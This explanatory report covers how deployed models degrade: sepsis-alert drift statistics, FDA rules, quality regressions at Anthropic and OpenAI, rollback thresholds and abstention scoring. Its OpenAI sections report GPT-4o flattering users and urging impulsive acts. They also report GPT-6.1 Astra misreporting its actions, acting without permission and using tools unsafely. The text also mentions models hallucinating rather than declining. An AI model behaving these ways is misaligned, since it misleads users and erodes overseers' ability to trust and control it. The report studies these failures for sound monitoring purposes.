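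The model had performed poorly before the pandemic too. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 stays at the same hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

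Their summary measure was the area under the curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores from after that moment. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later work at the university that found the model no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before any treatment or tests.

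Both episodes concern the first version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees and can be tuned on each hospital's records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. One of them was Michigan, which had since resumed using the first version for alerts.

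| At the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with 60% of cases caught | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis within their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using those early scores. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

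### Three kinds of change

A model predicts an outcome $Y$, such as sepsis, from inputs $X$, such as temperature and blood tests. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, $P(X)$ (covariate shift) | The risk for a patient with given inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$ | A city hospital takes over rural practices and treats a different population |
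| How common the outcome is, $P(Y)$ (label shift) | What patients with and without the disease look like, $P(X \mid Y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter |
| The relation between inputs and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$ (concept shift) | Possibly the inputs | A new virus causes fever without bacterial sepsis |

The correct repair depends on the kind of change. Suppose the share of patients with pneumonia doubles from 7 to 14 per cent, and the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before. The odds of pneumonia for every patient then rise by the same factor:

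$$\frac{0.14/0.86}{0.07/0.93} \approx 2.16$$

If the model gives a patient a 20 per cent risk, the odds are 0.25. The corrected odds are 0.54, or a risk of 35 per cent. The hospital can apply the same correction to every prediction and keep the model. With concept shift, no single correction works for every patient, because some patients' risk may have risen while others' has fallen.

Concept shift can start with an administrative decision. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model that treats an order for a lactate test as a sign of sepsis, because doctors order the test when they suspect it. If a new policy requires the test more often, an order is only weak evidence that the doctor suspects sepsis.

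Real events rarely fit only one row of the table. Within a few weeks, the pandemic halted planned operations, brought in a new disease and changed what a fever was likely to indicate.

### Outcomes that come late or change

A hospital can detect a decline by tracking the model's accuracy, but only once it knows what happened to each patient. In the four health systems, patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 6 to 11 days, so a hospital that confirms cases at discharge learns of a problem a week or more late. If a model predicts cancer within five years, the hospital has to wait five years to check its predictions.

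Treatment also changes the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors give antibiotics early and prevent half of those cases. The records then show 20 cases and 80 apparent false alarms. The measured share of correct alerts falls from 40 to 20 per cent because the alerts led to effective treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such actions confounding medical interventions.

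The bias can also inflate a model's measured performance. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold an operation that would have saved him, the death counts as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can harm patients and keep a good AUROC, and that a lower AUROC after deployment can be a sign that a model is helping patients.

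The 2026 evaluation counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can help create the case it is credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came in, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Running both versions without showing clinicians the alerts would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

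### Measuring how far the patients have changed

Because outcomes are late and unreliable, many monitors compare only the inputs, or the model's scores, with those from an earlier period. The simplest common measure is the population stability index. The analyst sorts the earlier patients into bins by age, temperature or score, and then counts the share of current patients in each bin:

$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

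Here $b_i$ is the share of earlier patients in bin $i$ and $a_i$ the share of current ones. Suppose four bins each held a quarter of the earlier patients.

| Bin | Earlier | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |

Analysts usually read an index below 0.1 as no important change and one above 0.25 as a major change, so 0.23 is just short of major. These cut-offs are rules of thumb that nobody derived from a rate of false alarms or from harm to patients, and they do not account for the number of bins or patients. Merging the four bins into two lowers the index to 0.17 for the same patients. With ten bins and only 100 current patients, the index exceeds 0.1 more than a third of the time even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 patients, a shift from four equal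 bins to 28, 26, 24 and 22 per cent is almost certainly real, but the index is only 0.008.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. For every value of a measurement, it compares the share of earlier patients at or below that value with the share of current ones, and takes the largest gap. In the example, half of the earlier patients but only 30 per cent of the current ones fall in the first two bins, so the gap is at least 0.20. With 200 patients in each group, chance produces a gap above 0.14 only about 5 per cent of the time. With 50 in each, a gap of 0.20 could easily arise by chance. The test accounts for sample size, but it examines one measurement at a time. It can therefore miss a change such as fevers becoming less common in young patients and more common in old ones, because the overall distributions of age and temperature may both stay the same.

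Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records or images. A function $k$ gives each pair of patients a similarity, and the measure combines three averages:

$$MMD^2 = \overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})} + \overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but 0.5 between old and new patients, the result is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this difference, the software repeatedly shuffles patients between the groups and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

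The fourth method trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If the two groups are alike, it will be right about half the time on records it hasn't seen. If it is right on 600 of 1,000, the groups almost certainly differ. The classifier also shows where they differ. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new records and gives a patient an 80 per cent probability of belonging to the new group, patients of that type are now about four times as common as before. But the difference may be only that the laboratory changed the format of its reports.

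### Testing every day

Suppose a hospital runs one of these tests every morning and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

A hospital that tests every day for a change in its patients, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would get about 18 false alarms a year. It could require much stronger evidence, lowering the daily chance to 1 in 7,300 so that the chance of any false alarm in a year stays near 5 per cent, but it would then notice real changes later.

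Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use bounds that remain valid however often anyone looks at them. The hospital first works out an upper bound $U$ on the model's original error rate. As outcomes come in, it updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the current error rate, and it raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase it is willing to tolerate. In one of their experiments, 1,000 original cases put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. A model with a measured error of 10 per cent would then trigger an alarm only once the lower bound passed 17.5 per cent. If the error has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the hospital chooses, such as 5 per cent.

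Another approach treats the test as a bet. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, start with a notional stake of 1 and bet that the patients have changed. For each new patient, the software calculates $p$, roughly the share of cases so far in which the model's error was at least as large. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet on unusually large errors multiplies the stake by $1.5 - p$, which averages 1 in that case, so nobody can expect to get rich. If the model starts making large errors and $p$ is 0.05 for patient after patient, the stake grows by 45 per cent each time and passes 100 at the thirteenth patient. In general,

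$$P(\text{the stake ever reaches } c) \leq \frac{1}{c}$$

when nothing has changed. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever being false, even if the hospital checks it every hour for years. Statisticians call this running stake a conformal test martingale.

The basic version reacts to any change, including a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to past patients who resemble the current ones, using the kind of classifier described above. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the software compares them mainly with earlier young adults and raises an alarm if the errors still look unusual. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. An alarm from both suggests that the patients are too different for the reweighting to handle, while an alarm from the first alone suggests concept shift.

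On three data sets, this method detected concept shift three to five times as fast as a test of the Podkopaev and Ramdas type. On data about medical spending, for example, it needed an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for the other test. A hospital that confirms 20 outcomes a day would collect 116 cases in about 6 days and 537 in about 27, plus the time it takes to learn each outcome. The main reason to use the slower test is that it can ignore small declines, but the comparison set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to zero, which removed that advantage.

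The guarantee also depends on assumptions. Earlier versions of the paper omitted one from the main theorem, and Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with only three observations. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, but those assume that patients within each period are independent of one another, which an outbreak on a ward would violate.

### A shift that does no harm

The four bins in the earlier table could be age groups. If the fourth bin holds the oldest patients, an index of 0.23 means that the hospital is treating more people at high risk of sepsis. If it holds the youngest, the model's task has probably become easier, but the index is the same, so a measure of divergence can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

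Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared monitoring a network's performance with monitoring its inputs and outputs for changes. The network checked 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario for 14 conditions. Its AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but maximum mean discrepancy, applied to the images and the network's outputs, detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, with some delay.

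The experiment is often cited, fairly, as a reason to monitor data as well as accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy monitoring missed any harm. The network may have gone on recognising its 14 conditions as well as before. But software had extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, so the pandemic could have distorted those answers too. The network also had no category for COVID-19, so failing to detect the disease could not lower its AUROC.

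Averages can also hide harm when the patients a hospital checks don't match the mix it treats. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a tool raises false alarms for 8 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month. The false-alarm rate in this sample is 9.7 per cent. If the hospital's patients change from 90 per cent men to 90 per cent women, the true rate rises to 23.3 per cent, but the rate in the sample stays at 9.7 per cent. Monitoring the tool's inputs would detect the change in patients.

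Such monitors need a lot of data. When the researchers artificially raised the proportion of men, they needed samples of 4,000 images and a 40 per cent enrichment to detect the change, and samples of 500 were never enough. Sensitivity also varied between groups. A 5 per cent enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but with patients over 65 it took 30 per cent.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether an alarm means harm. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. They then shifted the outputs of a second pair of networks. The feature monitor missed all six shifts, while the output monitor caught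 the four larger ones, which also made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

The researchers also applied 30 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of tests and the output monitor in 52 per cent. Changes in the output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities would become, while the feature monitor best predicted the loss of AUROC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before choosing a monitor, and it still needs confirmed outcomes to find out whether that harm has occurred.

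For a sepsis model, it would be sensible to use both the daily share of patients with an alert and a sequential test on confirmed cases. A change in the daily share could prompt someone to investigate, as it might have in March 2020. The hospital could then use the sequential test to decide whether to keep the model in use. The limit on the daily share can be fairly sensitive, because a false alarm would only lead to an afternoon's work, not the removal of a working warning system.

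### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI models. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft from January 2025, covers a device's whole life cycle. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, quotes the agency as recommending "how and when" manufacturers should describe their plans for monitoring performance after sale. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of an agenda, below the most urgent topics. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

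The rules on planned changes are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, describing future updates to a model and how it will test them. A change to an approved high-risk device normally requires a further application, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change consistent with the plan doesn't, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), companies must specify and validate the changes beforehand and carry them out exactly as planned.

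A plan of this kind could contain most of a degradation specification, including the measured decline in performance that would trigger an update and the test the new version must pass. But few manufacturers seem to even plan to monitor their models. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with plans for monitoring them after deployment.

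People also disagree about what the rules should cover. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026).

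### When retraining is the wrong response

A change plan makes it easier to retrain a model whenever its performance falls. That can be the right response to slow drift, because a decline over years leaves time to collect new data and test a new version. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise 7 more false alarms than in the earlier period.

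Other causes call for different repairs. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a routine update to the records system can change the definition of a variable. If temperatures start arriving in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, the hospital should convert them back, because retraining on a mixture of the two would build the fault into the model. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, correcting the odds is quicker and needs far fewer patients. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with simple corrections of this kind when a model crosses a preset limit, and retraining only if they aren't enough.

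In a sudden shift such as the pandemic, retraining may come too late. Three weeks into the first wave, Michigan had few completed cases to retrain the model on, and treatment was still changing. Switching the alerts off was faster, though it left staff to find sepsis without them. A hospital that plans to do this has to keep its nurses practised in screening patients by other means.

Retraining can undo a model's success. Of the same 100 flagged patients, 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment and 20 do so with it. A model retrained on the treated patients' records gives similar patients a risk of 20 per cent. If the alert limit is 30 per cent, the alerts stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and the number of cases returns to 40. The next retraining raises the estimated risk and restores the alerts, but by then 20 more patients in every 100 have developed sepsis. *Feedback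 loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that few developers account for such effects. To avoid the cycle, a hospital has to record which treatments followed an alert and estimate what would have happened without them before it uses those patients' records as training data.

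## Hosted language models that got worse after an update

A hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers and reaches users over the internet, can get worse when the provider changes something, even if its users and their questions stay the same. Users may have no way to return to the old version.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three faults in the software that runs the model.

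| Fault | What it did | Requests it reached | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of those to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into program code | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
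| Word selection | Sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August; reversed on 4 and 12 September |

The share of requests misrouted understates how many people the routing fault affected. About 30 per cent of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even if only 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30 per cent chance of having at least one go to the wrong server. But the requests weren't independent, because a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. Some people therefore had a much worse week than the average suggests, and others said online that they had noticed nothing.

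A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks at random among the most likely. The word-selection fault was in the fast approximate method Anthropic used to find those words, which under some conditions returned completely wrong ones. A workaround for a related bug had hidden the fault since December 2024. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the fault. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

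Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try changes by hand, and released new software to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers.

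The number and persistence of complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the case as closed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault. Anthropic has since written tests that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was no longer much slower.

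### What counts as a failed request

Companies that run online services often set a service-level objective, a target such as "99.9 per cent of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget. A service with 10 million requests a month may fail 10,000 of them, and once it has, its engineers stop releasing new features and work on reliability. Agreeing on this limit in advance spares the people who want to release features and the people who handle complaints from repeatedly arguing about when to stop.

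All this depends on the definition of success. A web server's reply usually counts as a success if it arrives in time without an error code. By that measure, an English answer with a Thai greeting in the middle is a success, and so is a confident wrong answer.

Anthropic could have counted every misrouted request as a failure without anyone reading the answers, because software can compare a request's length with the type of server that received it. If the error budget had allowed 0.1 per cent of requests to fail over 30 days, a steady misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent would have used it up in less than four days, around 9 August. At 16 per cent, it would have taken four and a half hours.

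The figure must also be specific enough to reveal a problem with a single model. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident for GPT-6.1 Sol with a status-page notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The opening notice did not specify whether the model's answers were wrong, slow or missing. The status page reports availability as a total across all models, customer tiers and types of error. If one model handles 5 per cent of the traffic and fails a tenth of its requests, the total falls by only half a percentage point.

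Wrong answers need a different kind of limit, because even a model that is working normally makes mistakes. A provider can test the live service every day on a fixed set of questions with known answers and limit how far the score may fall below its usual level.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the old version answers 80 per cent of such questions correctly and the new one 78 per cent. If each version gets its own random sample of questions, the number needed per version is

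$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 6,500 questions per version. A fall half as large would need four times as many.

Giving both versions the same questions is much cheaper. Most questions are easy for both or too hard for both, and these tell the engineers nothing about which version is better. Only the questions on which the versions differ matter, and if $d$ is their share,

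$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,d}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If the old version is right and the new one wrong on 4 per cent of all questions, and the reverse is true on 2 per cent, then $d$ is 6 per cent and about 1,200 questions are enough. If the two sets of results were unrelated, $d$ would be about 33 per cent and the saving in questions would disappear. Randomness in the answers raises $d$, because even two runs of the same version can disagree. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise but multiplies the cost. A provider that repeats the test daily also needs to guard against accumulating false alarms, as hospitals do.

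A service-wide average is impractical for detecting a fault like Anthropic's first one. If misrouted requests succeed 70 per cent of the time instead of 80, and 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls by 0.08 points. Detecting that drop would take about 3.9 million questions before the change and as many after it, while comparing the two types of server directly would take about 290 questions on each. A provider should therefore test every type of server separately and send each question in a fresh session, since a test that stays on one server can miss the fault.

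### Same model, worse product

Complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping changes, this time in the product around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium reasoning gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could choose the higher setting, but most kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had known about the decline but misjudged how much of it users would accept. The new default deliberately gave up some quality for speed, although Anthropic's statement in the same account that "we never intentionally degrade our models" may be true of the models themselves.

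The change of 26 March introduced a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it went on deleting at every turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. The company tripled a model's score on a set of puzzle games by keeping its earlier reasoning and turning on compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long session.

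The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The company later had two of its own models review the faulty code, and the newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when it was also given the surrounding code.

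On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to about 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company then removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, two models scored 3 per cent lower with the instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

A drop of that size can easily happen by chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 80 to 77 per cent would take two separate samples of about 2,900 questions each, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it used. Checking many evaluations also makes a chance drop more likely to turn up. But chance is a less convincing explanation when two models show the same drop, and withdrawing one sentence had almost no downside, so the company was right not to wait for better evidence.

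Anthropic fixed some of the faults before it explained them to users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its account. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counts seven weeks of silence, during which users assumed that the problem was on their side, and argues that developers need a signal during an incident. That seems right, though in early March Anthropic could not yet distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It could have announced that it was investigating much earlier than it could have given a diagnosis.

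### Releasing to a few users first

Anthropic now promises gradual releases and "soak periods" for changes that might reduce quality. During a soak period, a change runs for some time before it reaches more people. A provider might give a new version to 1 per cent of users for two days, then to 10 per cent, then to everyone. Before each increase, it compares the new version with the old one, which is still serving the other users, so a surge in traffic affects both.

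The provider has to watch a canary group for longer than the failure takes to develop. The 26 March bug required a session that had been idle for an hour, so a canary group watched for 30 minutes could not have produced a case. The provider must also test the changes it intends to ship together, because testing each one alone can miss their combined effect. The word limits, for example, caused damage in combination with other changes to the instructions.

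Agreeing on rollback criteria before the release matters because, by the time the results arrive, people have worked on the update for months and want it to be good. The criteria should fill in every part of a degradation specification and name who can order a return to the old version. That version also has to remain available, and engineers must be able to reverse each change separately. Anthropic reversed the word-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but left it in Opus 3 for another eight days, until user reports suggested that model was affected too.

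### The update that users preferred

OpenAI's best-known bad update was to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and was released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group, who liked it. The update made the model sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

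The probable cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Training uses several reward signals to score the model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company's automated tests generally gave good results, and ratings and usage were favourable in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they complained mostly about tone and style, and none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns.

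By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was behaving badly. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem, because the trial measured user approval, which flattery increases. Adding more users to the trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's failure was different, since better statistics could have helped a great deal there.

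OpenAI responded by committing to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is an indirect measurement or a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It had previously used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

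### A strict rule or a lenient one

If the provider can measure a quality, it can at least calculate how often a rule goes wrong. The next table gives that rate for each rule, using the test with 1,200 shared questions.

| Roll back if the measured score falls by | Harmless update withdrawn | Real 2-point fall missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 16% | 3% |
| 1.4 points | 2% | 20% |
| 2 points | 0.2% | 50% |

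A team that considers a 2-point fall unacceptable can easily make the mistake in the last row, which is to roll back only when the measured fall reaches 2 points. Chance makes the measured fall smaller than the true one half the time, so this rule misses half of the updates with a true fall of 2 points.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 updates cause a real 2-point fall and the other 90 do no harm. The strict rule withdraws about 14 harmless updates and misses almost none of the bad ones. The middle rule withdraws 2 harmless updates and misses 2 bad ones. The strict rule is therefore better than the middle rule only if a missed decline is more than about seven times as harmful as a mistaken rollback.

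A seven-to-one ratio may not be justified for a slightly worse programming assistant, because a mistaken rollback delays a real improvement, can bring back bugs that the update had fixed and takes engineers away from other work. The ratio looks easy to justify when an update encourages people to act on their anger, because restoring the old model doesn't undo what a user did on the updated model's advice.

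A provider can partly avoid the trade-off between the two error rates by running more questions the same afternoon. With 4,800 shared questions and a limit of 1 point, both rates drop to about 0.2 per cent. If a smaller test shows a fall of between 0.7 and 1.4 points, the provider could therefore hold the release at 1 per cent of users until the larger test is finished.

### A limit for flattery

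No such table exists for flattery, because nobody agrees on what to count. A crude test would be to submit each of 500 mediocre business plans twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model recommends going ahead with 30 per cent of the plans when they are a stranger's but 42 per cent when they are the user's own, the gap of 12 percentage points measures flattery. The provider might then refuse any update that widens the gap by more than 3 points.

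This would be better than nothing, and setting the limit relative to the current version avoids deciding how much flattery is acceptable overall. But a 3-point limit would be as arbitrary as the hospital analysts' cut-offs. The test would also miss a model that fuels a user's anger at a relative, and training against it could produce a model that criticizes business plans but still flatters users about everything else. Some of what looks like flattery is also ordinary kindness, such as giving a beginner gentler feedback on a first poem than a publisher would.

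The testers' judgement covers a wider range of problems, but OpenAI's commitment to act on it doesn't specify how strong an objection must be. The remark that the GPT-4o update felt "slightly off" would be weak grounds for stopping it if testers felt that way about every second update, even if it looks like a clear warning in hindsight. OpenAI could find out by recording the objections to each release and comparing them with later complaints. In the meantime, it could let any two testers hold a release until someone has written a test for what concerns them.

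OpenAI stopped a release over a model's behaviour in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. However, it was less lazy about finishing tasks.

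Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. The release criteria need a threshold for each, measured on the same tasks, because a model could easily meet one and still be useless. For example, a model that asks permission before every step never exceeds its authority but hardly finishes anything.

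## Language models that should decline and agents that should stop

A language model can apply a degradation threshold to one answer at a time, whereas a rollback withdraws an update for every question. The model declines questions it would probably get wrong, which researchers call abstention. The threshold is the lowest confidence in an answer at which the model should still give it.

Language models often answer questions they should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. According to the paper's theory, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of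 birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage it from doing so.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, which grades answers on a ten-point scale, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

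They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. With $t$ = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper gives this penalty as 2, which is the correct value for a target of two-thirds. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, one with a 75 per cent chance earns nothing, and one with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6.

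A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 25 per cent chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it gets 67 right and 33 wrong on average. If it declines the 40 hard ones, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. With one point per right answer and no penalty, answering everything scores 67 and declining the hard questions scores 57. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the scores become −32 and 48.

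A company can also derive the target from the harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer is $c$ times as bad as a right one is good, the target should be $c/(1+c)$, which is 90 per cent for $c$ = 9 and 99 per cent for $c$ = 99. A quiz app and a service that answers questions about medicines therefore need different targets, even if they use the same model. Kalai and colleagues accept that a general benchmark can't reflect every use, so its targets will be somewhat arbitrary. They want the instructions to include the target so that a single model can do well at every target. They also want targets added to established benchmarks, because one more test of made-up facts would have little effect alongside all the tests that reward guessing.

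### Confidence that matches results

The rule works only if the model's confidence means something. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Testers can measure this by sorting $N$ answers into bins by confidence:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|$$

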